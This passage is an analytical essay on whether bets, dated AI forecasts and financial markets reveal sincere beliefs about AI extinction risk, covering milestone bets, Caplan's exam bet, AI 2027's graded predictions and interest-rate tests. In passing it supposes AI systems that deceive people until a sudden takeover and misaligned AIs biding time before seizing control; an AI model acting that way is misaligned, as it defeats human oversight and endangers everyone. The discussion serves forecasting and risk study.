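The psychologist Paul Bloom has described a case that fits Caplan's accusation better. A computer science professor told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. If so, it is hard to believe that he meant the 99% literally, because someone who did would have little reason to save for retirement. But the professor may have avoided the question only because he thought it was none of Bloom's business, which Bloom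 admits was fair.

Research on how people behave near death gives Caplan less support than he might expect. According to the LessWrong post, people who learn that they have a fatal illness change their donations, investments and spending only moderately, apart from medical costs. These people have no reason to doubt their prognosis or to try to impress anyone. If even they manage their money much as before, a pessimist's ordinary saving and spending are weak evidence of insincerity.

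### People who did expect the end

There is one careful experiment on people who expected the world to end soon and had set a date. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy everything else that October. In the weeks before 21 May, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered his followers a choice between $5 right away and a larger sum four weeks later, after the predicted day. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but attached no importance to Camping's date.

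The Adventists showed ordinary impatience, but nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately to any later sum, up to $500. If we ignore impatience, that choice makes sense only for someone who thinks there is less than a 1% chance that money will be useful in a month. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the probability that a participant's choice would take effect, which changed the cost of acting on the belief, but this made no detectable difference to the followers' answers. Several followers told the researchers that they were making other decisions consistent with the belief, similar to those in news reports of believers spending down their bank accounts or closing businesses.

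This design avoids most of the problems with the extinction bets. The participants chose in private, so they couldn't be showing off. They owed nothing afterward, so nobody had to trust them to repay. The experimenters offered up to a hundred times the immediate payment for waiting, while Caplan and Grilo asked for only twice what they had paid up front. The loan objection applies in theory, since a follower with good credit could have accepted the $500, borrowed against it and spent the money before the date. Nearly all the followers took the $5 anyway, which suggests that ordinary people's choices reveal more about their beliefs than a perfectly rational person's would.

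The experiment supports a limited version of Caplan's accusation. People who are certain that the world will end within weeks do act on that belief with their own money. If an AI pessimist claimed to be certain that it would end next month and still wanted the later $500, we could reasonably conclude that the claim was insincere. Few AI pessimists claim this. Most spread their probability over decades, and someone who gives a 5% chance of doom by 2030 should choose almost as a skeptic does. The same offer with a gap of several years might still distinguish people who say 90% from people who say 5%, and it would be a fairer test than asking them to go into debt.

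The reply that a loan is just as good also fails if repayment depends on something other than survival. One reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a misaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If the AI is never built, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. No bank offers a loan with those repayment terms.

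These terms match Yudkowsky's claim that such an AI would kill everyone if anyone built it. Ignoring interest, he should accept them only if he thinks the chance that someone builds the AI and humanity survives is below 1%. If he thought it 50% likely that someone would build it, he would have to think the chance of surviving it was below 2%. Twenty years of growth at 5% would turn the $10 into about $27 and raise that second limit to a little over 5%, which is still a very confident forecast. The sum is too small to prove that he meant it. The two of them would also have to agree on whether the AI was superintelligent and misaligned while it was running and they were still alive.

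Bets on events that would come before any catastrophe avoid that problem, and the LessWrong post recommends them over bets on the catastrophe itself. Caplan has also made a bet of this kind, on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044, which he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would rise if enough people expected AI to bring either extinction or sudden wealth, so these rates can also serve as a test of collective belief.

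## Bets and dated forecasts about AI milestones and economic growth

In a stand-in bet, a pessimist and a skeptic bet on something measurable that should happen before any catastrophe, so both can expect to be able to collect if they win. The event must also be relevant to their disagreement. Bettors have often found events to which they give different probabilities, but those events rarely provide much evidence about whether AI will kill or disempower anyone.

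### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

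- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
- A developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each.
- AI wins a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad.
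- A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at nearly human speed, without breaking anything.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and a LessWrong user called Tomás B. accepted for $500 a side. For a deadline of 1 January 2030 they asked for 3 to 1 odds, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it was worth making.

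One commenter saw no conflict between the offer and the post that had provoked it, because someone who gives a claim a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that is worth taking only if the chance is above 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. This holds for the exams, but less clearly for the robot and the car, because an AI could be dangerous without being able to do physical tasks such as stacking a cabinet. The original post described a hypothetical AI that was superb at software engineering but hardly better than existing systems at understanding the physical world.

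Few people accepted, which later led a reader to wonder whether LessWrong's users believed what they said. Another commenter had already pointed out that tying up $1,500 for eight years to win $500 returns only 33%, or less than 4% a year. That explains why people refused the 2030 bet, but not why they refused the even-odds bet, which would double a winner's stake in less than four years, although $500 is a small sum to bother with. Barnett's explanation was that few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were.

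Barnett had not looked at the MATH problems either. Within three months, Google's language model Minerva scored about 50% on them, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. The earlier record had also come from GPT-2, a small and old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 deadline. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the first deadline, and both men paid.

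In his retrospective, Barnett called nearly all of his reasoning about the milestones poor. The computing power that developers used had been doubling every six months, so that milestone required only that the trend continue. Programs could pass the tests in APPS without being correct. He still thought he had been right about the robot. By 2025, AI had passed the milestones based on benchmarks and mathematics, but not those for the robot and the car.

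One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original post's claim, since he had offered the bet to test it. But passing this test was weak evidence for the claim. Suppose someone gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, and thought that at least two milestones had a 95% chance of arriving by 2026 if it was true and a 50% chance if it was false. The milestones' arrival would raise the claim's probability to 45%, whereas their failure to arrive would have lowered it to 4%. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from December 2025, describes the same asymmetry with chess. If computers couldn't play chess, that would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, but they have played it well for about thirty years and AGI did not quickly follow.

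### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 Barnett instead bet on faster progress, against the economist Bryan Caplan, soon after ChatGPT earned a D on one of Caplan's labor economics midterms. Caplan (2023) explained in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and that enthusiasm for AI was close to mass hysteria. They bet $500 each, and Barnett paid in advance. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may replace a flawed exam.

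Caplan had won all 24 of his earlier bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, but this one was going badly for him within about three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) gave GPT-4 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C in 2023, a B within three years, and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He first suspected that the answers were in the model's training data, but friends who knew the subject told him they were not. Later that year he wrote a new midterm and scored GPT-4's answers at 74 out of 90, which removed much of the remaining doubt (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

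Caplan did not concede in the spring of 2023, because he saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That figure is reasonable for an AI that usually earns an A. If the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it will get at least five As out of six about 89% of the time, which leaves Caplan about an 11% chance. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, a market on the exam bet gave him a 7% chance. It was related to another market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

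When Caplan announced the bet, a reader noticed the flaw in his reasoning. Someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95% of the time but will miss every one that succeeds. A base rate is a sensible starting point, but the estimate should change with evidence about the particular case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jump from a D to an A in three months has a 30% probability for a technology that will deliver and a 2% probability for one that won't. Someone who initially gives the technology a 5% chance of delivering should raise that to 44% after seeing the jump.

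### Bets on economic growth

Barnett and Besiroglu based their bet on benchmarks because people who expect a sudden takeoff may expect almost no economic effect before it. Barnett thought there was a "huge gap" between good test scores and AI that reshapes the economy. Other bettors have tried to use direct measures of the economy.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will dramatically change the world economy but doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. In their bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output after inflation is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, and at 3% a year it would less than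 double. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history.

Caplan judges the outcome himself and has promised to count output that official statistics miss. Karnofsky's example of such output is huge amounts of goods that misaligned AIs produce for their own purposes, without attacking people or making them richer. The terms do not require AI to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. Either man's death cancels the payment, so Karnofsky would collect nothing if AI killed everyone.

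In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the trader Andrew Ho made a bigger bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a document on Moll's website, sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old. Measuring from a peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100, it would have grown by almost 18% from the bottom, but not at all from the peak. Both sides agreed to count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AIs.

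| Bet | What the side expecting rapid change needs | Its stake against the other side's | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones by 2026 | At least two of seven milestones | $500 against $500 | 50% |
| Milestones by 2030 | The same | $1,500 against $500 | 75% |
| Caplan's exams, by January 2029 | An A on five of six exams | $500 against $500 | 50% |
| World output, to the end of 2044 | Four times the 2024 level, or half | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
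| US output per person, to the end of 2033 | 15% above the previous peak | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

The break-even figures assume that money is worth the same whoever wins. A boom would make most people richer, so someone who accepts the growth bet for the money should think a boom somewhat more than 20% likely. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival, and they might arrive too late to do the most good.

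Freddie deBoer, who had complained that nobody can refute an undefined singularity, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would remain basically normal until February 2029, as Kling relates in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer chose economic measures so that nobody could shift the terms afterward, and he would lose if even one of a long list of conditions failed. But the thresholds favor him. One condition allows employment among software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers to fall by up to 45%. A win for deBoer would therefore rule out an economic upheaval, but not very large changes.

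### The dated predictions of AI 2027

Bets usually concern one or two events, while a scenario can contain dozens of predictions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. A fictional American company, "OpenBrain", automates coding, uses AI to speed up its own research, and then develops superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and a misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, it slows down and makes its AI safe, and people survive.

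Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander, who wrote that introduction, also worked on *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI a year after his post, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

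In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened. The table includes some of its results and one from August.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI assistants can order food or edit a budget, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct |
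| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead | Late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| China combines its AI projects and gives them priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The best SWE-bench score, for example, had risen by only 2.5 points from 72%, about a fifth of the predicted gain, and the leading company took six months instead of the predicted two to reach a value of $500 billion. The 65% figure is an average across categories, which they used because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive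 predictions to be on schedule.

By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate had risen to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two figures are not fully comparable because the August one left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, which had been among the worst misses. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but they added that they might have picked a poor measure.

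Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for publishing their misses. But converting every result into a pace of progress makes their scenario hard to refute. If progress ran at 30% of the predicted pace, they could still say the story was correct but late. They do check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they have not said what would count as that. If they had given a probability for each prediction, readers could have scored the predictions with less room for judgment.

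In November the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

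Their own model also failed here. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance to a multiplier of 1.7 or more by November. A rival forecaster who gave it 20% would have scored more than two bits better.

### Dates that keep moving

In the 2025 post about an AI bubble, the writer accuses people who expect AGI soon of "kicking the can" and compares them to Elon Musk, who had predicted for about seven years that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029," the writer says. The Metaculus forecast for AGI had also moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. If it kept slipping by three years every year, the forecast in 2033 would be 2057, an extrapolation the writer admits is ridiculous.

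The title of *AI 2027* did not match the forecasts even when it came out. Lifland's median date for an AI that codes better than any human was then 2030. The story showed how events might go if AI progressed quickly. Over the following year he and Kokotajlo moved their dates later, then earlier. These are their medians for the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

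| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to coding agents that improved faster than its forecasters had expected. By November, all the forecasters thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This system would be stronger than an Automated Coder, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

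A median omits most of the information in a forecast that spreads probability over many dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues published the full range. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before mid-2027, and another 10% that it would arrive after October 2070. Its failure to arrive by 2031 would not refute this forecast, but each year that passes without it should shift the probabilities toward later dates.

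The median date in a forecast can move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in the ten years from 2026 to 2035 and thinks each year is equally likely. The median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI, nine years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2031, though the forecaster has made no mistake. A slip of three years in one year, like that on Metaculus, requires further evidence that progress is slower than expected.

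Whether repeated misses show that a forecaster is making an error depends on how confident the forecasts were. If someone says every year that there is a 90% chance of success within twelve months, seven failures in a row should happen only once in ten million tries, but if they say 10%, it should happen almost half the time. Tracking the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, also helps to check for bias. If forecasters already expect to lower this probability next year, they should lower it now. Yudkowsky had complained about such predictable changes on Metaculus.

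The forecasts from the AI Futures Project pass that test better than critics suggested in 2025, because the dates later moved the other way. But Kokotajlo's median fell by about two years between December and August, which is a reason for caution about the confident dates of November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

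### The skeptics' record

The bubble post's writer expects the bubble to burst "eventually", perhaps in six months and perhaps in three years, which makes the prediction very hard to refute. The writer also asserted that AGI was not even close, and the events of 2026 have made that forecast look worse.

Skeptics have lost most of the milestone bets that have come due or are nearly decided. Barnett and Besiroglu lost theirs, and Caplan was on course to lose his within months. Alexander (2025) reports that he won a bet about image generation in June 2025, when ChatGPT 4o met the criteria that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had failed to meet in January 2024. A commenter who works with robots predicted in 2022 that AI would not meet any of Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmark or mathematics milestones even by 2030. Some believers in rapid progress also did badly, including another commenter on the bet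 offer who expected AI to meet all seven milestones by 2024.

This record is biased in favor of people who expect fast progress. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored ten forecasts she had made in January. She had given AI an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implied about five successes. By mid-August AI had clearly completed two and arguably two more. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI had solved the hardest olympiad problem but had not organized a wedding. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Any bet favors such tasks too, because the two sides have to write down what counts as success.

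Benchmarks do not always outpace the economy, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that the AI Futures Project also helped analyze. Participants expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Barnett publicly moved his median date for AI to transform the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he later expected US growth to pass 5% a year between 2035 and 2040. His Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil expected it between 2055 and 2060. Caplan revised his views less than Barnett did. He admitted that GPT-4 was an exception to his rule about new technologies, but he still compared AI to electricity when he bet against Karnofsky.

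Barnett and Erdil disagreed by about twenty years over when growth would take off, but neither became a pessimist about extinction, and both signed *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their views are consistent because a person can expect powerful AI soon and also expect it to do what people want.

### What a milestone cannot distinguish

The table separates the speed of progress from alignment. Each cell gives illustrative probabilities before and after a milestone arrives, in that order. The milestone has a 90% chance of arriving on time if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, whether or not AI is aligned.

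| | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | AI passes the tests and people stay in charge: 20% → 33% | AI passes the tests and later takes over: 20% → 33% |
| **Slow progress** | Most milestones come late and people stay in charge: 40% → 22% | Most milestones come late, and so does the danger: 20% → 11% |

When the milestone arrives, the probability of fast progress rises from 40% to 67%. The probability of misalignment rises only from 40% to 44%, and only because this example assumes that misalignment is more common when progress is fast. Within each row, the relative probability of aligned and misaligned AI doesn't change. We can use a milestone to estimate how soon we need to know whether AI is aligned, but not to determine whether it is.

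The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same earlier events, so even if every prediction up to the split came true, readers would not know which ending to expect. Karnofsky's bet deliberately combines good and bad outcomes, since he wins if there is a boom or a collapse. The growth bet would also pay out if misaligned AIs were producing a boom while they waited for a chance to take control.

Barnett has proposed a question closer to the dispute. In his Manifold market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. The condition is met once advanced AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do. Yudkowsky then has 24 months to say clearly and publicly that his predictions of doom were incorrect. If every human dies in that time, the site cancels the market. One recorded price implied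 a 46% chance of an admission.

People who lived through such a transition would have learned something about alignment as well as speed. If a pessimist had given survival for those two years a 5% chance and a skeptic had given it 95%, survival would earn the skeptic more than four bits of credit. But the market's 46% price is for whether Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and traders who bet against an admission may think he would be stubborn or have a good excuse. The market counts any system with at least the general ability of GPT-3 as advanced, so AI that is no smarter than people could meet the condition, while his prediction is about AI that is smarter. A smarter AI might also wait longer than 24 months before acting.

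The price doesn't measure how likely people are to survive, because the market is cancelled if everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Barnett could instead each state, without staking any money, how likely people are to be alive two years after AI that outperforms humans at nearly all work has taken over most of that work.

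## What financial markets say about AI catastrophe

Caplan, Grilo and the pessimists they bet against had to negotiate each extinction bet in person. On financial markets, anyone can stake much larger sums on the future at any time. A skeptic can therefore ask why pessimists don't use them, and why prices show no obvious sign of the danger. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the issue in January 2023 on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes. His post, *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, recommended the essay on interest rates by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. He has since asked many pessimists whether they are "short the market", and he suspects that those who say no don't fully believe their own claims.

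A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, making a profit if the price has fallen. Someone who sells at $100 and buys back at $60 earns $40 before fees. They benefit only if the price falls while they can still spend the $40. If AI kills everyone on a day when share prices are at a record high, the short seller will have lost money on the trade.

### Pessimists and the stock market

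Many pessimists have told Cowen that nobody can short the apocalypse. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that signs of trouble would push some prices down beforehand, so a short seller could spend the profits on relieving suffering in Somalia for a few years before the end. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen quotes a fuller version of the pessimists' answer from the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, in which case a short seller would lose heavily. He also sees a smaller but serious chance that AI will kill everyone, which would make any profit useless.

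Cowen suggests keeping most of one's money in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" puts. A put is the right to sell something at a set price until a set date. If shares trade at $100, the right to sell them at $70 is cheap because it pays only in a crash, and the buyer can lose no more than the put cost. Because most of the money stays in shares, this approach addresses Chivers's worry about missing a boom. It addresses his worry about extinction only if the puts pay before the catastrophe. Cowen thinks many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include an earlier stage of alarm when they would.

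Some invented figures show how much depends on that stage. Suppose $1 of puts pays $20 if share prices crash within the year, so that a buyer breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5%. The chance of a crash from ordinary causes is only 3%, but sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. A pessimist who sees a 50% chance of extinction over twenty years would put the chance in any one year at about 3.5%. If a crash always comes before extinction, the pessimist's total chance of a crash is about 6.5%, and the puts are worth buying. If a crash comes first in only three cases out of ten, the total is about 4%, and the puts are too expensive. A pessimist can therefore reasonably decline to buy puts, but only if they expect the catastrophe to come with little warning.

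Holding a hedge while waiting for a catastrophe also costs money. One person who looked for a hedge against an AI disaster 4 to 20 years away found nothing suitable. A fund that gains when investors expect bigger price swings had lost 90% of its value in about five years. Even the covid crash only returned it to its level of about three and a half years earlier.

At a 2024 conference in Berkeley, several pessimists insisted to Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because the AI would deceive people until then. He replied that they were predicting that nothing in the coming years would persuade any more investors, which he took as a sign of a weak argument. But share prices could stay high even if the pessimists won many people over, since an investor who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2035 may still want to own shares in chipmakers until 2034. Cowen's point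 is stronger against pessimists who expect no further evidence of any kind before the end, because they have to explain how they became so confident without it.

Some pessimists did invest according to their beliefs, but they bet on rising prices. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), the commentator Matthew Yglesias describes the advice he received from people worried about AI safety. Some told him to buy Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and this paid off well for him. Others recommended options that pay if the whole stock market soars, the reverse of Cowen's puts. Yglesias explains that these people believe AI will transform the world and may then cause human extinction. The transformation matters most to an investor, and optimists expect it too. People who call AI a bubble disagree with both groups about what to buy.

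Cowen gives pessimists little credit for buying shares such as Nvidia, because shares earn a normal return on average even if their owner's reasons are wrong. He thinks people reveal their real beliefs through what they bet against. He is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence of danger, since optimists expected it too. But the purchases are evidence that some pessimists act on their forecasts. Yglesias still finds it "a little embarrassing" that the pessimists' view is not easier to tell apart from optimism.

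### Interest rates under extinction and under growth

Chow and colleagues proposed a test that uses long-term real interest rates instead of a fall in share prices. A real interest rate is the yearly return on a loan after inflation, and anyone can read it from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect to be much richer soon and so need the money less. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher returns, so both the fear of extinction and the hope of an AI boom should raise the rate.

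Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule. With the risk of death as a separate term, it is

r = d + m + ηg.

Here r is the real interest rate, and d is impatience, or how much people prefer to have something a year sooner even when they are in no danger. m is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, for example, consuming 1% more makes another dollar worth about 2% less to a person.

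If there is a 50% chance of extinction, spread evenly over twenty years, a lender has only half a chance of being alive to collect and will want twice the repayment. Money that doubles in twenty years grows by about 3.5% a year, so m is about 3.5%. Chow and colleagues set d at 1%, η at 1 and ordinary growth at 1.8%, which gives a real rate of 2.8% without AI. The risk of extinction raises it to 6.3%.

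| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Yearly risk (m) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 14.3% |

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%. If investors in general had put the chance of extinction at 90%, or even 50%, the rate should have been far higher. But a 5% chance adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. The 30-year rate had risen by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks, and nobody could detect a quarter-point effect among movements of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors did not put the chance of extinction as high as 50%, but they don't help much in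 judging whether investors shared an estimate like Garfinkel's, in the low-to-mid single digits.

Chow and colleagues also built a model that combines extinction with growth. Based on Cotra's forecasts, they gave transformative AI a 2% to 4% chance of arriving in each of the next thirty years. They assumed that its arrival would carry a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, about three points higher than without transformative AI. If investors had seen a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the rate should have been 6.5 points higher. The same chance within five years would have added 13 points, and a 10% chance by 2043 only half a point. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and did not seem to think it especially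 likely even within thirty to fifty.

The rule has better support for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. There is no such record for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at evidence from people whose life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The effect on spending seems weaker if, as the LessWrong post on betting reported, people with a fatal illness change their spending only moderately.

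The rule also assumes that nobody is left to use the savings. A disaster that ruins the economy but leaves survivors may lower real rates, because people save to protect themselves against it. An investor who feared that people would survive but permanently lose control might therefore buy more government bonds.

### Who would correct a wrong price

Chow and colleagues treat low interest rates as evidence about AI because they expect investors to correct mistaken prices. Long-term bonds lose value when rates rise, so anyone who foresaw a rise could profit by selling them short. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of one fund of long inflation-protected bonds by about 60%. They estimate that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds as a whole. One of their examples of investors' foresight is from 1954, when shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement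 of hydrogen bomb tests, although no public information had revealed that the bombs used lithium.

Yudkowsky objected that a trader who correctly foresees extinction never gets paid. He doubted that everybody would recognize the danger even as the world was ending, so rates would never jump and short sellers would never collect. By contrast, the people who bought lithium shares could sell them and spend the money. We normally trust a price because anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it, but a sudden extinction would remove that reward.

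Chow and colleagues had anticipated this. They answered that someone who refuses to bet on rising rates for this reason must both expect a very sudden takeoff and doubt that investors are good at finding out what is coming. That is a fair challenge to pessimists who expect AI to transform the economy well before it becomes deadly. Christiano, one such pessimist, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds. Yudkowsky accepts both conditions, so the challenge does not apply to him.

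They also replied that people who expect extinction can gain by borrowing more or saving less, as in the comparison between loans and extinction bets. This holds even if the end is sudden and other investors never agree. If enough people borrowed more or saved less, interest rates would rise even if no one profited from a trade.

A single well-informed fund can move the price of one company's shares, but people can raise long-term interest rates by saving less only if they own a large part of the world's wealth. Several critics argued that those who expect powerful AI soon control too little money for this, and that the ones who do invest prefer AI shares, which offer higher potential returns than a bet against bonds. If so, long-term rates roughly reflect what the average wealthy saver thinks about AI. That supports Cowen's remark that most people who have heard the pessimists' arguments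 are unpersuaded, but it is much weaker evidence that those people are right.

The covid pandemic offers some support to both sides. US share prices did not peak until about 20 February 2020, after some people online had been warning of a pandemic for some time, so investors can be late to notice an unfamiliar disaster. But some of the people who warned of it bought puts, as Cowen recommends, and made large profits. They were able to profit because other investors recognised the danger within weeks and nearly everyone survived.

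### Bond yields when new AI models come out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how rates change when there is news about AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, they studied 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds, the yearly returns that buyers receive, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points.

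To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same period and measured the changes around those. For bonds of ten years or more, a change as extreme as the real one had a probability of only 2% to 3%. They had expected unusually large movements in both directions, since some releases impress people and others disappoint. The movements were of ordinary size but mostly downward.

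Under the Ramsey rule, a falling rate means that investors now expect slower growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. Andrews and Farboodi add the possibility of "bliss", an abundance so complete that money stops mattering. A bond is useless to its owner after either "doom" or bliss, so the two have the same effect on its price. According to their model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points, lowered expected growth by 0.066 percentage points (if η is 2), or had a smaller effect on both.

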